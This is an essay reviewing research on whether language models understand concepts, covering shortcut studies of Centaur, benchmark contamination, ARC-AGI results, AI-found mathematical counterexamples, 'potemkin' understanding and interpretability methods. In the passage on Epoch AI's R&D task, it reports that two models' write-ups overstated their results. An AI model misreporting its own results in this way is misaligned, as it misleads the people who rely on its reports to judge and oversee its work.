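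In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (published online in December 2025), Liu and Ding (2026) argue that Centaur relies on superficial cues. They used the four tasks on which it had done best, including one in which participants learn from points which trees to plant in two gardens. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed the instructions from the records, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice. When they removed everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur had learned such habits without understanding the tasks.

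The order to output J is the weakest of these tests, because Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to obey instructions. If a record shows someone alternating between I and J for fifty rounds, a good predictor should infer that this person is not following an order to press J. Removing the instructions is also inconclusive, because the rest of the record still describes each tree, the participant's choice and the points it earned. The records with only choices are better evidence, since they contain nothing about the task. But Centaur did significantly better with the complete record on all four tasks, so it must also have used the other information.

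Xie and Zhu make a similar criticism in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur could beat the specialized models without a task description, but that it did worse than them on other tasks when it wasn't given the earlier choices. Centaur's developers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

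An independent study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), gives a more favourable picture. It trained fourteen smaller models on the same records. In 27 experiments, it then replaced what people saw and what happened to them with placeholders, but kept the participants' choices and the layout of the text. If the choices and layout were enough, the models should have done about as well as before. Instead, they lost 75.7% of what they had learned and fell below chance. This is strong evidence that these models used the content of the experiments, but the figure may exaggerate how much. A model with no useful information can still score at chance by guessing, so the unfamiliar placeholders probably also disrupted the models' predictions.

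Oh and Gobet also found that the training didn't carry over well to new experiments. On new participants in familiar experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur. On eighteen new experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model not trained on the records. This comparison puts the smaller models at a disadvantage, but it suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the experiments in their training data. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in those kinds of experiments, but don't consider them theories of the mind.

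Even perfect predictions would not show that Centaur works as people do. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's.

### The same problem in different words

Another way to look for shortcuts is to change a problem's details but keep the method for solving it. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, although the best models' scores hardly changed.

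The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the small ones and got 185. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all of them is a shortcut that usually works. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested are now more than two years old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

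Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied the same idea to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that has been public for years. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of 100 questions, one with different wording and one with names replaced by descriptions. In the second version, for example, "Paris" might become "the city with the Eiffel Tower". Six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the reworded ones and 54.5% on those with descriptions.

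The drop from the original questions to the descriptions averaged 7 points but varied widely by model and subject. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but only 2.1 in history.

These figures are too weak to rely on. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so the drop in law amounts to roughly three questions per model. Questions with descriptions are also harder, because the reader has to identify Paris before answering. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the reworded questions than on the originals, possibly because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests that something went wrong in collecting its answers. The breakdown by subject also gives an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7, although both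 averages should come from the same answers.

A further experiment offers better evidence that the models had stored some of the test. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each question and asked the models to fill it in. Five of the six models reproduced the exact option 13% to 21% of the time. A model can sometimes guess a missing option, for instance when the others are 10, 20 and 30, but knowing a subject is rarely enough to produce the exact wording of a wrong answer. A model that has stored a question may still be able to work out the answer, so this result does not show how much of its score depends on memory.

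### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The ARC-AGI puzzles avoid this problem by giving each task its own rule. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed them to measure how well a system handles something new. In the first two versions, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is.

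People reliably score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% about three months later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose quickly, with the winning score in the annual competition going from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

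These ARC-AGI-3 scores come from a standard setup that doesn't always suit the model. In the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarized older material, and got 38.3% instead of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra can carry notes from one step to the next in the standard setup, but it scored 99.9% with a setup that preserves its reasoning, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with its reasoning preserved.

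Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. This seems right, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. The 99.9% is therefore the better guide to whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, while the 62.7% is more relevant to someone who plans to use it without memory of its earlier reasoning. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median for people who completed them, so it did not succeed by trying everything.

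So language models can now solve some puzzles whose rules they have to discover. A sceptic can still object that only the individual puzzles are new. Once the format is public, developers can train models on similar games, and a model may learn the mechanics that game designers tend to use. Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give this objection some support. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. This is a single comparison, and it does not include Astra, which is much stronger on ARC-AGI-3.

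### New results in mathematics

Unlike a puzzle, an open problem in mathematics has no answer that anyone already knows. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with one unit between neighbours, a point away from the edge has four others at that distance. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, it has twelve, because a move of three steps across and four up is also exactly one unit long (3² + 4² = 5²). Erdős conjectured that carefully chosen grids of this kind are about as good as any arrangement can be.

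In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had settled most of another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial formulas that move points. For example, the formulas (*x* + *y*², *y*) move the point (1, 2) to (5, 2), and the formulas (*x* − *y*², *y*) move it back. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how much such formulas stretch space around each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the move. The counterexample shows this is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check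 it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points end up in the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Nobody had written down an answer to either problem, so neither model can have retrieved one, and Block's lookup machine could not have produced these results. Repeating the usual opinion would not have helped with the unit distance problem either, since most mathematicians expected Erdős to be right. The models may well have taken individual techniques from published work, as mathematicians do.

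The results don't reveal how the models got there. Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for a system that is often wrong, because it can check its attempts and throw the bad ones away. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. Someone who asks the same model a question once, and can't check the answer, gets the 1%. The successes also become famous while most failures go unreported, so a list of solved problems says little about how often a model succeeds.

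Tao's remark about brute force limits this explanation, because there are far too many possible formulas to try at random. Something must have directed the search towards promising ones. It could have been a good grasp of why the conjecture might fail, or a large stock of rules of thumb about which constructions tend to work. Human mathematicians use both. The result is strong evidence of an ability well beyond memory and blind search, but it cannot show whether the model relied on such a grasp or on rules of thumb.

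Models have been less successful at inventing methods when every attempt needs an expensive experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a method for training AI models as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two of the models had not come across the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

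This was only one task, and few human researchers would have matched the method on demand either. Still, the result is a reason for caution about generalizing from success in mathematics, where a Fable model had helped to find the Jacobian counterexample a few months earlier. Experiments give slower and noisier results than calculations, so a model can't try as many ideas or discard the bad ones as reliably. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results cannot show whether they could have invented it.

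## Explaining a concept correctly and failing to apply it

People who can explain a concept clearly usually get credit for understanding it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

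Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A potemkin occurs when a model misuses a concept despite correctly answering questions that would prove understanding in a person. If potemkins are common, exams written for people are not a safe way to find out what a model understands. It is also unsafe to assume that something which speaks and writes like a person must have a mental model of the world like a person's, though Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers, calls that assumption natural in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025).

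### Why an exam can work for people and not for models

The argument starts with X, the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function that marks each of them as valid (1) or invalid (0):

f : X → {0, 1}

One interpretation, f\*, is correct. A haiku is a three-line poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, so f\* gives 1 to every haiku and 0 to every other poem. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables is using a different function, which gives 0 to every real haiku.

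Nobody can check a person's answer to everything in X. Exams work anyway because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that only the correct interpretation in F_h gets right:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as a poem with eight syllables in the middle line, or as any three-line poem. An examiner shows a pupil a real haiku about a frog and a three-line pond poem with four syllables in each line, and asks which are haiku. A pupil with the eight-syllable rule wrongly rejects the frog poem, and a pupil who accepts any three-line poem wrongly accepts the pond poem. Anyone who gets both right must have the correct interpretation, so the two questions form a keystone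 set.

A model might interpret a concept in a way that no person does. For example, it might accept poems of 5, 7 and 5 syllables as haiku only if they are about nature. This model would pass the exam and then reject a valid haiku about a traffic jam. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, keystone questions are a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. They accept that a model that scores 95% on a sample of exam questions should score about 95% on more questions of the same kind. They doubt that the score shows whether the model can do the other things that people do with a concept.

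This reasoning is sound, but the definition of a potemkin is very strict. One wrong answer in X makes f differ from f\*, so by this definition a poet who once miscounts the syllables in "fire" would not understand haiku. The definition also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, but GPT-4o seems to have used one idea of rhyme to complete the poem and another to judge the result.

### The test on 32 concepts

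In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. One of the biases was the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something only because of what one has already put into it.

When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested how well it used the concept in three tasks. The classification task was to decide whether something was an example of the concept. The generation task was to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield". The editing task was to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

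The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). After a correct definition, their potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying, but not for the other two tasks, so that guessing, which gets half of the classifying questions wrong, would count as 1. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classifying answers wrong, compared with 40% for generating and 40% for editing.

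The published version of the paper gives the overall classifying rate as 0.44 in its main table and 0.55 in its appendix. The seven models' rates in the main table average 0.55, so 0.44 is probably a mistake.

The overall rates also hide large differences between subjects. This table gives the average share of wrong answers across the seven models, with the doubling removed:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
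|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models were fairly good at recognizing examples from game theory but usually failed to produce them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on only two of nine concepts. Some prompts added conditions that were hard to meet. One asked for a game with nine possible outcomes, a set number of which had to be Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Sometimes all the payoffs also had to be different. A student who knows what Pareto optimal means could easily get this wrong without pencil and paper. Game theory also supplied about four-fifths of all the editing answers, so the overall editing rate is a poor measure of how models did on poems or biases.

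The biases showed the opposite pattern. The classifying questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 31% of these questions wrong, but the psychologists accepted every example of a bias that it wrote and every edit it made. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable disagreements about messy posts.

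### Whether models agree with their own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, or it may have no stable idea at all. Mancoridis and colleagues used a coherence test to tell these apart. They asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In separate conversations, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a pair of words that nearly rhyme) and then deny that they are one.

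The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which a model's answers contradicted each other, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so its answers contradicted each other in 32% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than chance. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 (0.02 in the main table of the published version), which is a contradiction in fewer than 2% of cases.

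Because of this spread, a conclusion about "language models" drawn from GPT-4o alone would have been wrong about some of the models available at the time. Reasoning may explain part of the spread, since o3-mini is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so can check an example against the definition. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. But reasoning, which has since become standard in leading models, can't explain all of the spread, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 without it.

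A model can also be coherent and wrong. Benny applied his incorrect rules for fractions consistently, and a model with a stable misunderstanding would get a perfect score for coherence. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, but after defining a concept correctly it still got 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. o3-mini was the most coherent model, but the researchers did not give it the tasks on the 32 concepts, so it is unclear how well it would have used them.

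They did include it in a more general test, in which a model answers an exam question, writes related questions, answers those, and then grades its own answers. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. Each model also graded versions of its answers in which it had deliberately planted a small error, to catch models that approve everything. Overall, 31% of the grades were wrong. The error rate was 33% for o3-mini, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3, so the reasoning models had no advantage here.

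Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound on potemkins, because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves a bad answer. It seems safer to call it a lower bound on mistakes, because a wrong grade can come from an ambiguous question or a slip in a long calculation, neither of which shows that the model misunderstands the concept.

### What the results can bear

The biggest gap in the study is that nobody gave people the same tasks. The claim that potemkins are foreign to human understanding needs that comparison, especially for tasks as awkward as the game with a fixed number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept would not make. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then suggested 4 as the missing side of a triangle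 with sides of 7 and 2, although 4 + 2 is less than 7. Another model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. These examples are convincing, but the researchers picked them for that purpose, so they do not show how often models make such mistakes.

A definition is also a doubtful keystone for people. Ausubel warned that pupils memorize definitions, and many physics students can state Newton's third law but still get the forces in a collision wrong. If people often misapply concepts they can define, a model that does the same is failing in a way that people do too.

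Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with a harder keystone, which required a model to define the concept and also classify up to four examples correctly. They then tested whether models that passed could correctly answer ten more classification questions. The share of concepts for which models did so rose from 0.19 when the keystone was the definition alone to 0.40 when it also included four examples.

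The researchers describe this as a modest gain, but it is a doubling, and getting all ten questions right is a demanding standard. A model that has an independent 95% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The reply shows that a definition and a few correct examples were not enough reason to rely on these models, but it can't show that people would have done better.

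The doubled scores are a smaller problem. Scaling them so that guessing gets 1 is reasonable, but a reader who mistakes 0.55 for the share of wrong answers will think the models were wrong about twice as often as they were. The age of the models matters more. All seven came out in 2024 or very early 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model.

### Similar tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 32-concept test on models from 2026. The closest is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a set of tests built from the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the coloured-grid puzzles. The paper tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly with little reasoning to save costs. Models had to solve each puzzle, write a program for its rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed the rule, make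 a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but they passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. Part of this drop comes from requiring a pass on every task. A model with a 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. Each model did better than this kind of calculation predicts, because a puzzle that is easy in one task tends to be easy in the others.

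A further experiment helps separate potemkins from ordinary unreliability. If a model understands a rule but applies it inconsistently, asking the same kind of question five times should catch about as many failures as asking five different kinds once each. Beger and colleagues tried both on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five attempts at the same task did so in 20.2%. When they left out the task of making a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like inconsistency from one attempt to the next. The experiment covered only one model and puzzles it had already handled well.

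Beger and colleagues see more direct evidence of potemkins in cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. The program matched the wrong answer in only 21.1% of these cases, so the model was not just following its own rule. But this figure was bound to be low, because a correct program will almost never match a wrong answer. It would be more useful to know how often a model that can write the correct program gets other tasks wrong.

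Their results also suggest that defining concepts was so easy in the 2025 study because the internet is full of definitions of concepts like the haiku. No one had published the rules of the 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made, and on these puzzles writing the program was the hardest task for every model, with success rates of 6% to 25%. This task was also stricter than the others, because the researchers checked the programs on many grids. The models passed all five tasks on only 1% to 8% of the new puzzles. At least one member of the research team had solved each puzzle, but again nobody measured how people do on these five tasks.

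*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is a more direct successor to the coherence test, with 491 concepts and a wider range of tests. It compared what ten models produced with how they later judged it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69 on these tests, but only 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance, when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer it. GPT-4o, which had been the least coherent model in 2025, was close to perfect on several of the new tests, so a coherence score depends heavily on the concepts and the questions.

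Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a collection of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes by AI models, and found that more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of them. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The comparison between models is tentative because it covers only ten. One possible reason for the result is that a model which approves whatever it has written will look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from a stable grasp of a concept.

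Reasoning can also lead a model to miss an error in a definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models whether altered definitions of technical terms were correct. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one other model rejected. One definition stated that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. The researchers think the reasoning models filled in the missing words from what they knew, which an experienced engineer might well do too.

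### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

A similar gap appears when models reason about people. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others and to work out how these affect what they do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) tested these two parts separately. One of their tests, SimpleToM, uses two-sentence stories in which a character doesn't know something important. For example, a shopper might put a sealed carton of milk in her basket when the milk has gone sour. The model has to say whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying for it would be reasonable.

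Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters know, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model must have been repeating the same kind of mistake, most likely predicting what characters would do if they knew what the reader knows. Saxena and colleagues found errors of this kind in the models' failures.

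Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, closing nearly half of the original 70.5-point gap between recognizing and predicting. The score rose to 69.7% when the researchers also briefly trained the model on an answered question from a related story. The improvement from the reminder suggests that the model could often use the information it had about the character but did not do so unprompted, much like the people who solved the tumour problem after a hint. But 63.2% is still only 13 points better than guessing.

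Helping a model with one type of question sometimes made its answers to another type worse. When Saxena and colleagues replaced the reminder in the prompt with an answered question, Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. In a harder test, where characters' beliefs and feelings change over time and each question has seven or eight options, Llama got 22.0% of the questions right and Qwen2.5 7B got 42.2%, even when given a table of the correct mental states. These failures can't come only from overlooking the characters' mental states.

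The size of the gap also depends on the test. In another collection of stories, the difference between recognizing mental states and applying them was at most 8.5 points, and in the test with changing beliefs, Qwen2.5 was slightly better at applying them. The three models in the study were small, with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in larger models.

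## Evidence of concepts inside models

When a model wrongly predicts what a shopper with sour milk will do, its answer doesn't show whether it lacks the relevant concept or has it but fails to use it. Researchers try to find out by examining the model's activations. They use probes to read a property from the activations, sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and steering to test what happens when they change a feature.

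### How researchers look for a concept

These methods mostly assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie in that direction. As a formula,

a(x) ≈ c₁(x)f₁ + c₂(x)f₂ + … + cₙ(x)fₙ

where a(x) is the list of activations for an input x, each f is the direction of one feature, and each c(x) is the strength of that feature for x.

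A probe is a small program that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind with a network of three neurons. A researcher runs the network on many texts about cats and averages each neuron's activations, which might give (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching average and adds up the results. A text with activations of (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.86, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15, so the first is more likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers also subtract the average for other texts, because the cat average partly reflects what all texts have in common. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the method was at its height in 2016–2019,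 when researchers used probes to look for properties such as word classes and sentence length.

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that produces its own list of candidates. It might turn 4,000 activations into strengths for 100,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then try to rebuild the original activations from the few that are not. Its training minimizes

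‖a − â‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where â is the rebuilt version of the activations. The first part penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Afterwards, people or other models examine the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

Confidence in these features fell after the first successes. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different lists of features from the same model, and a feature that researchers had named "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. One possible reason is that the same activations can be broken down into features in more than one way. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals by 50 attributes, such as size and colour. A probe could find a direction for "elephant" and another for "large". But the activations for an elephant can't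 be the sum of "elephant" and all its attributes, because the attributes alone already add up to "elephant". An autoencoder could correctly list either the animals or the attributes.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is running:

a′ = a + αf

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Researchers can also hold the feature at a fixed strength, including zero.

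### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A direction labelled with a concept is only a candidate for the model's representation of that concept. Researchers can check whether it responds to the thing in all its forms, whether it responds only to that thing, and whether altering it changes the model's behaviour. They can also check whether the model uses it to succeed at its tasks.

The best-known candidate for a concept inside a model is Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found with a sparse autoencoder. Beckmann and Queloz report that it responds to pictures of the bridge, mentions of it in several languages, and indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". It can respond weakly to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco, but it reaches its highest levels only when the input involves the Golden Gate Bridge. If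 it responded just as strongly to the Brooklyn Bridge, "famous bridge" would be a better name.

When asked about its physical form, Claude usually answered that it had none. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude instead replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

It is less clear whether Claude uses the feature to succeed at anything. Beckmann and Queloz think the steering result shows that it does, but that conclusion seems premature. Steering raised the feature to ten times the maximum it reaches in ordinary use, and a model that talks constantly about a bridge is not answering questions about it well. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off and ask Claude what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. If Claude could no longer answer but could still name the Brooklyn Bridge, that would be good evidence that it relies on the feature.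 If it still answered correctly, it might be using another feature that carries the same information.

Templeton and colleagues found millions of other features in the same model. One of them, for transport infrastructure, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. In 2025 another group described a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)" and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. A single feature can therefore respond to very different forms of one thing, but these examples don't establish how many of a model's features do so.

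### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

Someone who understands how the world works can tell an unlikely event from an impossible one. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in eleven language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used four kinds of sentences: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday, which makes no sense).

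For every two kinds, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in little else, subtracted the activations at the full stop of one from those at the full stop of the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then classified new pairs by checking which sentence's activations lay further along that direction. Some of the new sentences broke different rules from the original ones. For example, the original impossible events broke laws of physics, while the new ones included a baby born with two wings. In other pairs, the two sentences had the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, using the directions was at least as accurate as comparing the probabilities that the model gave the two sentences, and sometimes much more accurate. The directions were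 less reliable in smaller models.

The directions also matched people's judgments. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict, from a sentence's position along three of the directions, how many people would call the event possible. They fitted another to the sentence's probability alone. This table gives some of their examples, with activations and probabilities from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

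| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but the directions also did better than sentence probability across the complete sets of sentences. As one model trained, the directions separated nonsense from everything else first and the improbable from the impossible last. Young children also have trouble telling the improbable from the impossible.

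Models can appear to do much worse when judged by their word predictions. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that under certain conditions every model they tested did worse than chance at rating possible events as more likely than impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". A brake is more closely related to cars, and predicting words depends on the topic as well as on what is possible. So a model can represent the difference between the impossible and the improbable without its predictions reflecting it. Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that changing these directions changes what a model writes, so it is unclear how much the models use them.

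In Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), Michael Lepori calls the results "some evidence" that models have encoded something like the causal constraints of the real world. His caution is appropriate, because a direction that separates possible from impossible events could rest on general principles or summarize thousands of separate facts about clouds, freezers and sleep.

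### How concepts form and fade

Researchers can also watch a concept form during training. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog" and "love", so that no model could already know the names. They trained four models of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on statements about these concepts, such as what a thing can do or what parts it has, and tested them with different wording from the training data. To see what the models would forget, they then trained them on unrelated biographies.

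For each concept, the researchers extracted a concept circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 70% of the model's performance on statements about that concept. The circuits became denser during the first one and a half passes through the data and settled after about five. During the training on biographies, they briefly became denser again and then thinned out. In GPT-2 Large, the model they studied most closely, concepts with denser circuits were learned better but also forgotten more, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.46, compared with almost zero for randomly chosen circuits. Correlations of this size account for only about a fifth of the variation between concepts, and most of the correlations were lower in the other three models.

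Circuit density still helped the researchers choose which old material to repeat in training. In a separate test on new real-world facts, GPT-2 Large retained 1.9% of them after training on the biographies. Mixing in 1% of the old material raised this to 11.8% when the researchers chose the material at random, and to 22.5% when they chose the concepts with the densest circuits.

Models learned a concept less well alongside similar concepts than alongside dissimilar ones. After GPT-2 Large learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, it gave the right answers an average probability of 57.5%, compared with 75.9% when it learned the concept with the 100 least similar. The other models showed the same pattern, though the gap was only about 7 percentage points in Qwen3 4B. This resembles Ausubel's description of rote learning, in which similar material interferes, more than his description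 of learning with understanding, in which related ideas anchor new ones. But models learned which categories things belonged to more easily if they had first learned the things' properties and uses.

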